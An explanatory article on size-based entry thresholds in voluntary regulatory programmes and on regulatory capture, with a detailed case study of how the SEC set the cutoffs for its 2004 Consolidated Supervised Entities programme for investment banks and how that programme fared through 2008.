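# Size-based entry thresholds in voluntary oversight programmes and regulatory capture

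## Voluntary oversight, size cutoffs and regulatory capture explained

In a voluntary oversight programme, a firm accepts supervision that it could lawfully refuse or leave. For example, a large company may show its tax plans to the revenue service before filing, a factory may invite safety inspectors in, and a developer of artificial intelligence (AI) may give government testers access to a model. Some of these programmes admit only firms above a certain size, and many mandatory laws also exempt firms below a certain size. The two kinds of cutoff look similar, and critics of both say that the regulated industry, or its biggest firms, set the cutoff to suit themselves.

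A voluntary programme has three parts: a rule about who may enter, an inducement to join, and a burden that members accept in return. The inducement may be lighter capital rules, fewer inspections, quicker answers from officials or a certificate to show customers. In exchange, members give the supervisor access to their records, report more than the law requires and pay for the staff and systems that the supervisor expects. A firm joins when the inducement is worth more to it than the burden, and it can leave when that changes. This limits the supervisor's power, because it will soon lose its members if it asks for more than the inducement is worth.

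### Three kinds of cutoff

An entry threshold is the minimum size at which a firm may join a voluntary programme. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) used one in its Consolidated Supervised Entities (CSE) programme, through which it supervised large investment banks from 2004 to 2008.

A coverage threshold is the size at which a mandatory rule starts to apply to a firm. For example, the Americans with Disabilities Act binds only employers with 15 or more employees. *Does Size Matter?* (2004), by the law professor C. Steven Bradford, lists this and many other examples.

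An upper size limit keeps large firms out of a programme meant for small ones. For instance, the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) runs a scheme, open only to smaller employers, that exempts well-run workplaces from routine inspections.

Coverage thresholds and entry thresholds give firms opposite incentives. A firm just below a coverage threshold has a reason to stay small, because growing would bring it under rules it probably does not want. *Regulatory Costs of Being Public* (2021), on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, treats the resulting cluster of firms below the line, known as bunching, as a measure of what a rule costs. An entry threshold instead keeps smaller firms out of a programme they may want to join, so those near it have a reason to grow or merge if the inducement is good enough.

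### Why regulators use size

The usual argument for size cutoffs starts from fixed costs. Reading a rule, working out what it requires and filling in the forms takes about as long in a small firm as in a large one. Installing a scrubber on a factory's smokestack costs the same whatever the factory's output. But the benefit of a rule usually grows with the amount of activity it governs, so below some size the rule's costs exceed its benefits.

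The evidence for this is decent but not uniform. Bradford cites an estimate by the economists Mark Crain and Thomas Hopkins that US firms with fewer than twenty employees spent $6,975 per employee on complying with federal rules in 2000, 60% more than larger firms. Later measurements, which the researchers summarised in Fortune (2024), show a different pattern. Firms of about 500 employees spent 47% more per employee than small firms and 18% more than large ones. The researchers attribute this to many rules exempting small firms altogether, while large firms spread their fixed costs widely. If so, the higher spending by mid-sized firms partly results from coverage thresholds and is not evidence against the effect of fixed costs.

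Supervisors have fixed costs too. Auditing a large firm takes more work than auditing a small one, but not proportionally more, so an agency with few staff covers more of an industry's output by auditing the large firms first. Australia's Productivity Commission makes this point in *Reducing the Regulatory Burden*. Size is also much easier than danger to measure from a firm's records. Bradford reports a 1981 survey which found that US agencies mostly used employee numbers, revenue, assets and market share, all of which firms already record for other purposes.

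Finally, failures at large firms usually do more damage. A bank with a million depositors can hurt more people than a bank with a thousand. This is the weakest of the reasons because it is true only on average. The law professor Richard Pierce, whose argument Bradford discusses, holds that small businesses cause a disproportionate share of the harms regulation is meant to prevent, and would do so even without exemptions.

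### Working out a cutoff

Bradford turns the fixed-cost argument into a formula. Let FC be the fixed cost of applying a rule to one firm, let α be the further cost per unit of the firm's size, and let β be the benefit per unit of size. The rule costs more than it achieves, and the firm should be exempt, when

Size < FC / (β − α)

Suppose that oversight costs a firm $2 million a year and the supervisor another $1 million, whatever the firm's size. Suppose also that the firm's expected harm (the damage it might do to others, weighted by how likely it is) equals 1% of its revenue, and that oversight halves this harm. Oversight then costs $3 million a year (FC in the formula) and prevents harm worth 0.5% of revenue (so β is 0.005). With α at zero, the break-even point is $600 million of revenue, above which oversight prevents harm worth more than it costs.

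A firm with $50 million of revenue might have $20 million of expected harm, perhaps because it handles something unusually dangerous. Oversight would prevent $10 million of that harm for $3 million, a net gain of $7 million a year. The supervisor should cover this firm, but a $600 million revenue cutoff excludes it. The cutoff also covers firms it shouldn't, such as one with $1 billion of revenue but only $2 million of expected harm, where oversight would prevent $1 million of harm and cost $3 million. Oversight is worth its cost only when expected harm exceeds $6 million, and revenue is useful only as a guide to whether it does.

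Lowering the cutoff to $50 million would also bring in every ordinary firm between $50 million and $600 million, each at a net loss. An ordinary firm at the bottom of that range has $500,000 of expected harm. Oversight prevents half of that harm but still produces a net loss of $2.75 million, so three such firms more than cancel the gain from overseeing the dangerous one. A better remedy is a second test that identifies the dangerous activity directly, provided the supervisor can find one that is cheap to apply.

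Bradford replies to Pierce that some exemption is still worth having even if small firms do more harm for their size, because the benefit of regulating a firm shrinks towards zero as the firm gets smaller, while the fixed cost stays the same. This is correct, but a regulator cannot use it to decide whether the cutoff should be $600 million or $600,000. Bradford also concludes that the case for exemptions becomes ambiguous once the cost of running them is included.

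### When firms respond to the cutoff

The calculation so far takes each firm's size as given. In *The Economics of Regulatory Tiering*, William Brock and David Evans (1985) instead modelled firms that differ in size because some have better managers. They studied tiering, the practice of putting lighter requirements on smaller firms. In their model, a regulator taxes harmful output, and collecting the tax imposes costs on both the firm and the agency. When compliance has economies of scale, tiered rules can in some circumstances be Pareto-superior to uniform ones, meaning that they leave somebody better off and nobody worse off.

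That result rests on strong assumptions. Louis Kaplow (2017) points out in *Optimal Regulation with Exemptions* that the "regulations" in the Brock and Evans model are really taxes on output, and that the government can observe each firm's type. Kaplow's own model drops both features. Firms differ in efficiency, and the government sees only how much each one produces. Each unit of output harms outsiders by h_N if the firm is unregulated and by a smaller amount, h_R, still above zero, if it is regulated. Compliance costs a fixed sum plus an amount per unit. The rule applies only to firms whose output exceeds a cutoff, q_E.

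When some firms still find it worthwhile to operate under the rule, firms fall into three groups. The most efficient produce well above the cutoff, q_E, and accept regulation. Those in the middle hold their output at exactly q_E to escape it. The least efficient would have produced less than q_E even without the rule.

Raising the cutoff a little has two effects. First, some firms that had accepted regulation drop to the exempt level. If such a firm used to produce q_R, its harm changes from h_R × q_R to h_N × q_E, which may be a fall or a rise. For example, a regulated firm making 100 units with a harm of 1 each does 100 of harm. If it drops to 40 unregulated units, it does 80 of harm when each unit does 2, but 120 when each does 3. Second, the firms already at the cutoff expand, which earns them profit and adds h_N of harm for each extra unit.

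Compliance costs do not appear directly in either effect, even though they are the usual reason given for exempting small firms. A firm on the point of cutting output to get under the cutoff is indifferent, because what it would save on compliance exactly equals the profit it would lose by producing less. The two cancel, leaving only the harm to outsiders. Kaplow concludes that higher compliance costs need not justify a higher cutoff, and that the best cutoff can be zero however high those costs are. Bradford's basic model cannot produce the second result because it leaves out firms that exist only because of the exemption. In Kaplow's model, these are small producers that could not have survived under the rule, and their output is the harmful, unregulated kind.

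There is some evidence that this happens. Kaplow cites work by Randy Becker and Vernon Henderson suggesting that US air-quality rules shifted production towards new small plants, which officials rarely inspected, and that air quality suffered. But the model mostly establishes what is possible. Which way a particular cutoff errs depends on the harm per unit and on how many firms are near the cutoff, and regulators seldom know either precisely.

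Small errors in estimating the return on public spending can also change the right cutoff a lot. The Productivity Commission analysed the payroll tax in New South Wales, which in 1997 exempted firms with payrolls under A$600,000. That cutoff makes sense if public spending returns about 38.3% more than the money raised. If it returns 39.6% more, the right cutoff is A$500,000. Nobody can measure the return to within a percentage point or so, so a wide range of cutoffs is defensible, and lobbyists can argue for any of them.

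### Who volunteers

Legislators decide which firms a mandatory rule covers, but firms choose whether to join a voluntary programme. They can make that choice by comparing the inducement with their own costs, without considering the harm they might do to other people.

In a voluntary version of the programme with the same numbers, members might get relief from some other rule worth 0.4% of their revenue. Joining costs a firm $2 million, so it pays to join above $500 million of revenue. The safe firm with $1 billion of revenue would get relief worth $4 million, so it joins. The dangerous firm with $50 million of revenue would get relief worth only $200,000, so it stays out whether or not the programme has an entry threshold.

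The firms with the most to gain from joining could also be the riskiest. Relief from capital rules, for example, is worth most to a firm that wants to borrow heavily. But whether a programme attracts risky firms depends on the inducement it offers, not simply on its being voluntary.

Kaplow finds that the best form of regulation is voluntary if the government taxes regulated and unregulated output, each at a rate equal to the harm it does. In the example, suppose the government charges every firm for its expected harm and also charges members for the supervisor's $1 million. The dangerous firm pays $20 million if it stays out. If it joins, it pays $10 million for the remaining harm plus $3 million for oversight, so it joins. An ordinary firm with $400 million of revenue pays $4 million outside and $5 million inside, so it stays out. A fully informed planner would make the same choices, and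 nobody has to set a size cutoff.

Governments do not generally levy such taxes, as Kaplow acknowledges. Fines and lawsuits are a partial substitute, but they deter small firms less because a small firm may be unable to pay for the damage it does. Where firms do not have to pay for harm through taxes, fines or lawsuits, which firms join depends on the inducement.

An entry threshold matters when a small firm wants to join. Kaplow's model includes a version of this case, in which some firms below the cutoff would rather be regulated because the government taxes only unregulated output and the fixed cost of compliance is low. If these firms can't volunteer, some will expand just past the cutoff so that they are regulated.

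### What counts as capture

Modern suspicion of size cutoffs owes much to the Chicago economist George Stigler. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), he argued that industries, as a rule, acquire the regulation that governs them, and that it operates mainly for their benefit. This idea has since been called "regulatory capture", though Christopher Carrigan and Cary Coglianese note in their chapter on the article that Stigler never used the phrase in it.

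Stigler argued that an industry with political power has reason to seek barriers to entry rather than cash, because a subsidy attracts newcomers who then share it. A barrier keeps the gains with the incumbents, the firms already in the market. He therefore predicted that every industry with enough political power will try to control entry, and that regulation will often slow the growth of new firms. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed US airlines, had not let in any new trunk carriers since Congress created it in 1938.

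In this account, small firms sometimes benefit more than large ones. They have votes and sympathetic legislators, and political strength does not follow market share. When the US government allocated oil import quotas in 1959, the smallest refineries got rights equal to 11.4% of the oil they processed each day, while the largest got 3.8%.

Later writers found the thesis too sweeping. Coglianese, writing in ProMarket, lists overclaiming first among its weaknesses. Sam Peltzman, another Chicago economist, has offered a milder version, which the blog Conversable Economist describes in *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). He argues that even a rule that does some good can hurt competition, because large established firms bear its costs more easily than small ones. On this view, a rule can favour incumbents even if no incumbent asked for it.

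Stigler's method is a bigger problem than the slogan. He held that scholars should infer a regulation's real purpose from its effects. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, object that this makes capture far too easy to find, because every regulation redistributes money and anyone who looks for winners will find some. One of their examples is a 1987 study in which the economists Ann Bartel and Lacy Glenn Thomas found that safety and environmental rules burdened small firms more than large ones, and called this predation. The finding does not establish that large firms sought this effect.

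Carpenter and Moss define capture more narrowly. Regulation, in law or in application, must move consistently or repeatedly away from the public interest and towards the interests of the regulated industry, and it must do so "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Anyone alleging capture should therefore

- offer a model of the public interest that others could show to be wrong,
- show that policy shifted away from it and towards the industry, and
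- show that the industry deliberately acted to bring this about, effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

An industry may benefit from a rule because of coincidence, a mistake, bureaucratic drift or a side effect of sound policy, rather than capture. Carpenter and Moss admit that their standard will miss some real cases of capture, but they think finding capture where there is none is a far more common error at present. That seems right for size cutoffs, since almost any cutoff favours somebody.

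They also distinguish weak capture from strong capture. Under weak capture, the industry has reduced the value of a regulation, but the public is still better off with it than without it. Under strong capture, the public would be better off if the regulation were scrapped or replaced entirely. A cutoff that lobbyists moved from $600 million to $800 million would probably be weak capture.

### Which cutoff would an incumbent want?

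Whether an incumbent wants a rule to cover smaller rivals depends on the incumbent's size and on whether the rule is mandatory. A $2 million compliance cost is 4% of revenue for a firm with $50 million in revenue and 0.1% for a firm with $2 billion. The larger firm may therefore welcome a rule that also covers its smaller rival.

| | A high cutoff serves | A low cutoff serves |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory rule | established firms just below it, which escape the rule | the largest firms, whose smaller rivals must now carry the same fixed cost |
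| Voluntary programme | the largest firms, which keep the inducement to themselves | established mid-sized firms, which can now get the inducement |

The direction of lobbying and the later pattern of compliance costs each reveal little on their own about whether capture has occurred. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, observes that compliance costs may weigh less on larger firms because of ordinary economies of scale or because of capture and special deals. An investigator cannot tell which from the cost figures alone.

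Other evidence can separate capture from ordinary administrative reasons:

- Drafts and staff papers. If the agency's own analysis supported one number, firms asked for another, and the final rule followed the firms without a new reason, capture becomes a serious possibility. If officials had settled on the number before any firm approached them, it becomes much less likely.
- The fit between the number and the stated reason. An agency with staff to supervise ten firms might sensibly put the cutoff where about ten firms qualify. A cutoff that falls neatly between two rivals, with no cost or staffing figure behind it, needs some other explanation.
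- The choices of comparable agencies. If a regulator with similar costs and no lobbying chose a similar cutoff, administrative reasons are probably enough.
- Letters, meeting logs and testimony that reveal what firms wanted and what they expected to gain. Intent is the part of the standard that data on outcomes cannot supply.

An inefficient cutoff is not enough to show capture, as Carpenter stresses in ProMarket, because agencies can choose badly without being captured. Showing capture still requires a benchmark, and the $600 million calculation is the kind Carpenter and Moss ask for, because a critic can dispute the 1%, the halving or the $3 million and get a different figure. But when cutoffs are as sensitive to their assumptions as the payroll tax exemption in New South Wales, such a benchmark will usually rule out only the more extreme ones. Among the remaining cutoffs, evidence of capture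 has to come from the record of who asked for what, and when.

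## How the SEC chose which investment banks could join its 2004 programme

Fewer than thirty firms could meet the entry threshold of the SEC's CSE programme. A member could use its own risk models to calculate part of its required capital, which usually lowered the requirement, but its parent company had to let the SEC supervise the whole group. The big investment banks had lobbied for the programme and only big firms could use it, as critics later complained, but neither fact shows that the banks helped set the size cutoff. The SEC published the letters it received, so readers can check whether the banks did.

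### The bargain

A broker-dealer trades securities for customers and on its own account. The SEC's net capital rule requires it to hold enough liquid assets to pay its customers and creditors if it has to close. The firm starts with roughly its net worth and subtracts whatever it could not sell quickly, which gives its tentative net capital. It then deducts a percentage of each securities position's value, known as a haircut, in case prices fall before it can sell. The result is its net capital.

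The SEC's *Alternative Net Capital Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2004) created the programme and let its members replace these fixed percentages with value-at-risk models, which large firms already used to manage their own trading. These models estimate the loss that a firm should exceed in only 1% of ten-day periods. The firm multiplied that figure by at least three, and quarterly checks of the model against actual results determined whether the multiple had to be higher.

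A broker-dealer with $3 billion of tentative net capital and $1 billion of haircuts has $2 billion of net capital. If its model estimates a ten-day loss of $200 million, it deducts $600 million instead of $1 billion, and its net capital rises to $2.4 billion. Its assets and debts have not changed, but it can now move $400 million to another part of the group and still report $2 billion.

The 40% fall in this example is the average the SEC expected. It estimated that 11 firms would cut their deductions by about $13 billion in total and earn an extra 0.2% a year, or $26 million, by using that capital elsewhere. The SEC admitted that this benefit was hard to quantify, partly because broker-dealers usually hold more capital than the rules require.

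In return, the parent company had to

- report on the finances and risks of the whole group every month, quarter and year,
- run a group-wide system for managing risk,
- calculate each month how much capital the group would need under the Basel standards, the international rules for banks, and
- open its books, and those of affiliates that had no other regulator, to SEC examiners.

A broker-dealer could leave by giving 45 days' notice, and the SEC could revoke its permission to use the models. Either way, the broker-dealer went back to the standard haircuts.

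The SEC wanted access to the parent companies of broker-dealers because it had seen one withdraw capital from its broker-dealer to meet its own funding needs. The SEC's *Alternative Net Capital Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2003), which proposed the programme, describes the failure of Drexel Burnham Lambert in 1990. Drexel's parent had more than $1 billion of unsecured short-term debt. When this debt became harder to renew, the parent drew on the capital of its broker-dealer, which was still solvent, and significant amounts went to other affiliates over several weeks. Congress responded by letting the SEC collect information about parent companies, but did not give it a general power to supervise them. A voluntary programme would let the SEC supervise parent companies that agreed to it, although some commenters doubted that the agency had the legal authority to run one.

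### Why European law made supervision worth having

A European Union (EU) directive of December 2002 on financial conglomerates gave some of these firms a reason to want supervision, despite its burdens. The directive required EU regulators to determine whether financial groups from outside the EU were supervised at group level in a way equivalent to the EU's own supervision. A group without equivalent supervision could face higher capital requirements in Europe, or have to set up a separate holding company for its European businesses. The Federal Reserve supervised American commercial banking groups, but the large independent investment banks had no supervisor that European regulators were sure to accept. The Securities Industry Association (2004), their trade body, called the issue particularly urgent.

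The SEC estimated that forming and maintaining a European holding company would cost a firm about $8 million a year. It expected five firms without a banking supervisor to join the programme and avoid this cost, saving $40 million a year in total. The estimated saving from capital relief was $26 million a year across all 11 expected members, or about $2.4 million each. By these estimates, European recognition was worth more than three times as much as capital relief to an average investment bank.

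That comparison depends heavily on the assumed 0.2% return. If the firms could earn an extra 2% on the $13 billion, the capital relief would be worth $260 million a year, far more than the European saving. The investment banks had pressed for capital relief long before the directive existed, which suggests that they valued it more than the SEC's figure implies. But the directive was the reason they needed a supervisor by a certain date, and groups that already had one therefore had less reason to join.

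### The exact cutoffs

To enter the programme and use the models, a broker-dealer had to maintain at least $1 billion of tentative net capital and $500 million of net capital. Once in the programme, a firm had to notify the SEC the same day if its tentative net capital fell below $5 billion. The SEC would then consider whether the firm needed to take remedial action, and it could impose further conditions. A firm could apply for an exemption from the $5 billion requirement.

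The SEC required firms to have at least $1 billion in capital to join, and set a warning line of $5 billion in capital for those that had already joined. Many readers know a different, incorrect test from Stephen Labaton's October 2008 article in the New York Times, published a few weeks after Lehman Brothers failed. Labaton reported that when the commissioners met to approve the rule, the staff assured them that it would be available only to firms with "assets greater than $5 billion".

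A firm that borrows heavily has far more assets than capital. Suppose a broker-dealer owns $60 billion of easily sold securities and owes $57 billion. It has twelve times the assets that Labaton's test would require, but only $3 billion of tentative net capital. It could enter the programme if its haircuts were no more than $2.5 billion, but it would have to tell the SEC immediately that it was below the warning line.

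The $5 billion figure may still have put off some firms that met the minimums, making the practical cutoff higher than the formal one. A firm with $2 billion could join, but it would have to either persuade the SEC to exempt it or start out at a level that the agency regarded as a warning sign.

### From 28 eligible firms to seven members

About 6,800 broker-dealers were active in the United States in 2003, but only 28 of them reported enough capital that March to meet both minimums.

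The SEC did not expect all 28 firms to apply. After talking to industry representatives, it concluded that the models would be worthwhile only for firms with at least $1 billion of haircuts, and 12 firms had that much. The SEC's other estimates suggest that the industry's figure was, if anything, low. The SEC estimated that reviewing and testing the models would take each firm 6,240 hours a year at $92 an hour, or about $574,000. A firm that saves 40% of its haircuts and earns an extra 0.2% on the saving gains 0.08% of its haircuts, so it needs about $720 million of haircuts to cover that cost alone. It would also have to spend an average of $8 million adapting its computer systems, which pushes the break-even point well above $1 billion.

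The SEC expected the capital relief to attract firms with at least $1 billion of haircuts. Net capital is what remains of tentative net capital after haircuts, so these firms needed more than $1 billion of tentative net capital to have any net capital left. The $1 billion minimum for tentative net capital therefore excluded none of them. The $500 million minimum for net capital could have excluded a few, such as a firm with $1.2 billion of tentative net capital and $1 billion of haircuts, which would have had only $200 million of net capital. For most smaller firms, the cost of running the models was a bigger obstacle than the entry minimums.

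When the SEC added the $5 billion warning line to the final rule, it reconsidered how many firms were likely to apply. Only six broker-dealers had reported that much tentative net capital in September 2003, but the reported figures left out some assets that the new rule allowed firms to count, such as securities with no ready market. Taking this and the comments it had received into account, the SEC lowered its estimate from 12 applicants to 11. Six of the 11 belonged to groups that already had a banking supervisor, and the other five did not.

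Seven groups eventually joined. The SEC directly supervised five of them: Bear Stearns, Goldman Sachs, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley. The Federal Reserve already supervised the parent companies of the other two, Citigroup and JPMorgan Chase, and the SEC relied mainly on that supervision. The forecast was right about firms without a banking supervisor but too high for the rest, of which two joined instead of six. This is consistent with European recognition being an important part of the inducement, since the banking groups did not need it.

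### What the industry lobbied for

Large securities firms had for years wanted to use their own models, and the SEC had asked for views on the idea in 1997. In February 2000 Henry Paulson, then the head of Goldman Sachs and later US Treasury Secretary, told a Senate committee that Goldman and other global firms had long urged the SEC to reform the net capital rule so that they could use capital more efficiently. In its release, the SEC described the new method as a response to the firms' requests.

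The SEC received 20 comment letters after it published the proposal in October 2003. By its count, five came from broker-dealers or their parent companies, five from bank holding companies, one from a securities industry representative, six from banking industry representatives, two from individuals and one from another regulator. The list of commenters in the SEC's *Comments on Proposed Rule* shows that the five broker-dealer letters evidently came from the same five investment banks that the SEC went on to supervise. No small or mid-sized securities firm appears on the list.

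The firms also met SEC staff in person. A memorandum by Gauch (2004), an SEC attorney, records a December 2003 meeting with the industry association and several broker-dealers, including Bear Stearns and Citigroup. Merrill Lynch had a separate meeting.

The industry's main letter came from the CSE steering committee of the Securities Industry Association. Ten firms helped prepare it, including all seven that later joined the programme. The committee wanted lower and simpler capital charges, early recognition by the EU and as little duplication as possible for groups with another supervisor. Merrill Lynch made many of the same requests in a separate letter by Morales (2004), one of its lawyers. The SEC accepted many, but not all, of these requests.

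| What firms asked for | What the SEC decided |
|---|---|
| Drop the plan to phase in the models over at least 18 months | Dropped it |
| Allow models for securities with no ready market, which the standard rule counted as worthless | Allowed them, with SEC approval of the model |
| Drop a 5% factor in the group's credit-risk calculation for loans to customers who buy securities on credit | Dropped it |
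| Let parent companies calculate the group's risk allowances less often than daily | Required them monthly |
| Leave groups with a banking supervisor to that supervisor | Largely agreed, and exempted them from SEC examination |
| Leave out or postpone the group's capital allowance for operational risk, such as losses from failed systems | Kept it |
| Let smaller broker-dealers in the same group use the models | Refused |

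The second of these changes was probably the most important for safety. Under the standard rule, a firm had to deduct the full value of a security with no ready market. Under the final rule, it could count the security as capital and deduct only the amount calculated by its model. The SEC acknowledged that this would weaken the liquidity standard, and gave the smaller deductions the firms had won as its reason for adding the $5 billion warning line.

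One letter opposed the central idea of using models that would lower broker-dealers' capital. It came from Leonard Bole, a consultant in Indiana who helped write software that financial firms used to meet capital requirements. As Labaton later reported, Bole pointed out that similar models had not protected firms in the 1987 stock market crash, or Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that nearly collapsed in 1998. This was a serious objection, but the release summarises it in only one sentence. His objection concerned what members would receive, not the minimum size for joining.

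This evidence makes a fairly strong case that the industry shaped the programme's benefits. It documents both the intent and the action that Carpenter and Moss require. Whether policy also moved away from the public interest depends on whether the new supervision was worth the lower capital requirements the SEC accepted in exchange, and the comment letters cannot settle that.

### Requests to move the cutoff

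The SEC proposed the minimums of $1 billion and $500 million in October 2003 and asked whether it should raise or lower them. Its release describes two replies, both in favour of letting more broker-dealers qualify.

One commenter asked the SEC to admit broker-dealers with less than $1 billion of tentative net capital if they belonged to an international bank with more than $1 billion of capital. The SEC did not name the commenter, but the request matches a letter by Uhlick (2004), head of the Institute of International Bankers, which represented foreign banks in the United States. Uhlick objected to reserving a large cut in required capital for "those very few broker-dealers of the largest size". He argued that many foreign banks far exceeded the $1 billion threshold even though their American broker-dealers fell short of it. Under the proposal, they would have to compete with large American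 securities firms that could hold less capital for the same business.

The other request came from Merrill Lynch, a likely member. Morales, on the firm's behalf, asked the SEC to let other broker-dealers in a member's group use the models, particularly subsidiaries whose obligations an eligible broker-dealer had guaranteed. The SEC quoted a sentence almost identical to the one in Morales's request.

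It makes sense that the requests came from these firms. An independent broker-dealer with $300 million of capital would have had to build the models and put its parent under supervision for a small saving. A broker-dealer of the same size inside Merrill Lynch could use models and systems that Merrill was already paying for, so even a small saving justified the low extra cost of including it.

The SEC refused both requests and adopted the minimums as proposed, saying the commenters had not considered "certain regulatory and bankruptcy considerations". It explained in a footnote to the Federal Register version that bankruptcy law and other rules may restrict transfers out of a bankrupt company. A rich parent is therefore no substitute for capital in the broker-dealer itself, because the parent's money may be out of reach when the broker-dealer's customers need it. A related danger had appeared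 at Drexel, where capital left the broker-dealer while its parent was in trouble.

The other industry letters had different aims. The European Banking Federation (2004), for example, wanted the SEC to defer to European banks' supervisors and accept their methods of calculating capital, but it made no request about the minimums. The Securities Industry Association focused on the models and recognition by other regulators.

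The SEC's file contains no request from a large firm to keep the cutoff high or to raise it, although the largest firms might have wanted a high cutoff to keep out rivals. The one large investment bank known to have asked for a change wanted a lower cutoff for its own subsidiaries, and did not get it.

The $1 billion and $500 million thresholds were already in the SEC's proposal, and neither the proposal nor the final rule explains where they came from. SEC staff had been talking to the industry beforehand, so a firm could have suggested the numbers privately, but there is no evidence that one did. The likely members also had little reason to lobby for a high cutoff, since most firms below it would have gained nothing by joining.

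The SEC based the $5 billion line on its staff's experience and on the capital that the most likely applicants already held. This is a reasonable way to set a warning level, which should alert the regulator when a firm's capital falls well below its usual amount. But it doesn't show how much capital such a firm needs to be safe. If all the applicants had held too little, a line based on their capital would also have been too low.

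The commissioners approved the rule unanimously on 28 April 2004. Commissioner Harvey Goldschmid said at the meeting that the programme was for "the big guys", and that if anything went wrong it would be "an awfully big mess". People have often quoted the remark since Bear Stearns collapsed in 2008, usually as a warning that the SEC ignored. It also shows a weakness in using capital as an entry test. A firm with more capital can absorb larger losses, but it generally has larger debts too, so a programme that admits only such firms applies its least tested rules to the firms whose failure would do the most damage.

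### A parallel scheme with a lower cutoff

At the same time, the SEC was working on a second voluntary programme, for what it called supervised investment bank holding companies. Congress had explicitly authorised it in the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999. The programme offered group-wide supervision, which a firm could show to European regulators, but did not itself give the broker-dealer a lighter capital rule. Groups that owned an insured bank could not join, with exceptions for a few kinds of bank.

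To qualify, a group had to own a broker-dealer with a "substantial presence" in the securities business. It could show this with $100 million of tentative net capital, a tenth of the minimum for the CSE programme. The SEC had used the same figure in its 1998 rules for specialised derivatives dealers, the model for its CSE proposal. Those dealers could also use risk models, but they did not hold accounts for ordinary customers.

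The two cutoffs are useful evidence because the SEC set them at the same time for similar supervision. The main difference was what firms gained by joining. The minimum was $100 million for firms that received only a supervisor and $1 billion for those that could also replace the standard haircuts with their own models. This fits the SEC's stated reason for the minimums, which was to leave a reserve against risks that the new method might not cover. If the SEC had wanted to keep smaller rivals from gaining European recognition, it would hardly have offered them that recognition through a second programme.

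Cutting the threshold by nine-tenths did not attract many smaller firms, because most had no use for the inducement. Lazard, an investment bank known mainly for advising on mergers, was the only firm to use the scheme. It was much smaller than Goldman Sachs or Merrill Lynch, but it had a large European business and so had a use for a recognised supervisor. Many other securities groups had by then acquired or set up insured banks, which could rule them out, and firms with no European operations had little to gain.

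Congress abolished the scheme in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, and the SEC repealed its rules in 2013. The same Act created a replacement at the Federal Reserve. A securities group can register for supervision there if a foreign regulator or foreign law requires it to have a supervisor for the whole group. The replacement has no minimum size, but no firm is publicly known to have registered.

### The minimums after 2004

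The model-based capital method remained in use after the CSE programme ended, but the SEC later raised the capital requirements for using it. In 2019 it raised the minimum tentative net capital from $1 billion to $5 billion, the minimum net capital from $500 million to $1 billion, and the warning level from $5 billion to $6 billion. The new $5 billion minimum matches the figure Labaton gave for the entry test in 2008, but he described it as a test of assets, and it still measures capital.

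The SEC noted that the broker-dealers already using the models held more than the new minimums, so the increase had little effect on them. A newcomer with $2 billion of tentative net capital could have applied under the 2004 rule but no longer qualifies. The change may well be sensible, given how badly some of these models performed in the financial crisis. But it is a more plausible example of a threshold that protects incumbents than the 2004 cutoff, because it raised the requirement for new entrants to a level that existing users already met.

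## What the SEC programme achieved before it closed in 2008

The CSE programme gave the SEC regular access to the parent companies of the five investment banks it supervised directly. SEC staff used this access to identify many of the weaknesses at Bear Stearns, but they did little to make the bank correct them before it collapsed in March 2008. That September, Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy, Merrill Lynch agreed to a takeover by Bank of America, and Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley moved under the Federal Reserve. The SEC announced the end of the programme on 26 September.

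The fullest account of how the programme worked is *SEC's Oversight of Bear Stearns and Related Entities* (2008, report 446-A), an internal audit by the SEC's Office of Inspector General, done at a senator's request. *Financial Markets Regulation* (2009), by the US Congress's audit agency, GAO, adds the SEC staff's own description of the programme and figures on the banks' borrowing.

### How the staff supervised five banks

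About 13 monitors did the regular supervision, with a team of three for each bank. Another seven people did inspections, in an office that had no head. SEC staff told GAO that the monitors met each bank's risk managers every month and its treasury and internal audit managers every quarter. The monitors also received new capital calculations every month. After two hedge funds managed by Bear Stearns collapsed in June 2007, they checked the firm's capital and liquidity every day.

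The SEC's monitors compared how the five banks handled similar business, and four banks changed their capital calculations as a result. One firm's capital ratio fell below the level at which it had to notify the SEC. The Inspector General thought the staff responded reasonably, and the firm later restored the ratio. According to the SEC staff, Bear Stearns added people to check its mortgage models after the staff complained that it had too few. But unlike the Federal Reserve, the SEC did not rate the risk management of the firms it supervised. It also did not use a detailed risk assessment to decide where to look hardest.

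Inspections almost stopped. In March 2007 the SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, began moving responsibility for inspecting the parent companies from the agency's inspections office to the Division of Trading and Markets, where the monitors worked. Over the next 18 months the division finished no inspections, though it had three under way. The SEC never inspected the whole Bear Stearns group again after examining it for its application to join.

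The transfer also left nobody responsible for problems that inspectors had already found. The inspections office thought following them up was no longer its job, while the monitors thought that the problems were minor and that the inspections office was still dealing with them.

The SEC's rule required outside auditors to report on each bank's system for controlling risk, but the staff let the banks' internal auditors do this instead. The Inspector General found no explicit authority for the change and questioned whether it was wise. The staff replied that outside auditors, worried about liability, would agree only to a box-ticking review, while the internal auditors did more thorough reviews. That may be true, but it left each bank's own employees reviewing the systems that helped determine how much capital the bank needed.

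### What the SEC could order a bank to do

In their reply to the Inspector General, SEC staff said they had always believed they could make a broker-dealer or its parent raise capital or shrink its balance sheet. The programme's rules let the SEC impose further conditions on a member when it considered them necessary in the public interest. The staff also said they had told members to cut large exposures to particular countries and financial instruments.

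The SEC could not take over a failing parent company and wind it down, and, unlike the Federal Reserve, it had no money to lend in an emergency. In July 2008 Cox asked Congress for a mandatory system in which the SEC could set capital and liquidity standards for parent companies, restrict their business if they fell short, and force them to sell parts of it.

A member bank could also respond to an unwelcome order by leaving the programme, but it would then lose its lighter capital rule and its recognition in Europe. Its threat to leave was therefore credible only when the order would cost it more than membership was worth.

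### Bear Stearns met the requirements and still collapsed

Bear Stearns, the smallest of the five banks, had to keep $5 billion in cash and easily sold securities, compared with $10 billion for each of the others. It held $7.6 billion in May 2007 and $21 billion in early March 2008. By its own figures, which the Inspector General did not recalculate, it also met every capital requirement throughout its membership. In the week of 10 March 2008, lenders and clients withdrew so quickly that by Sunday the bank had agreed to sell itself to JPMorgan Chase, with financing from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York.

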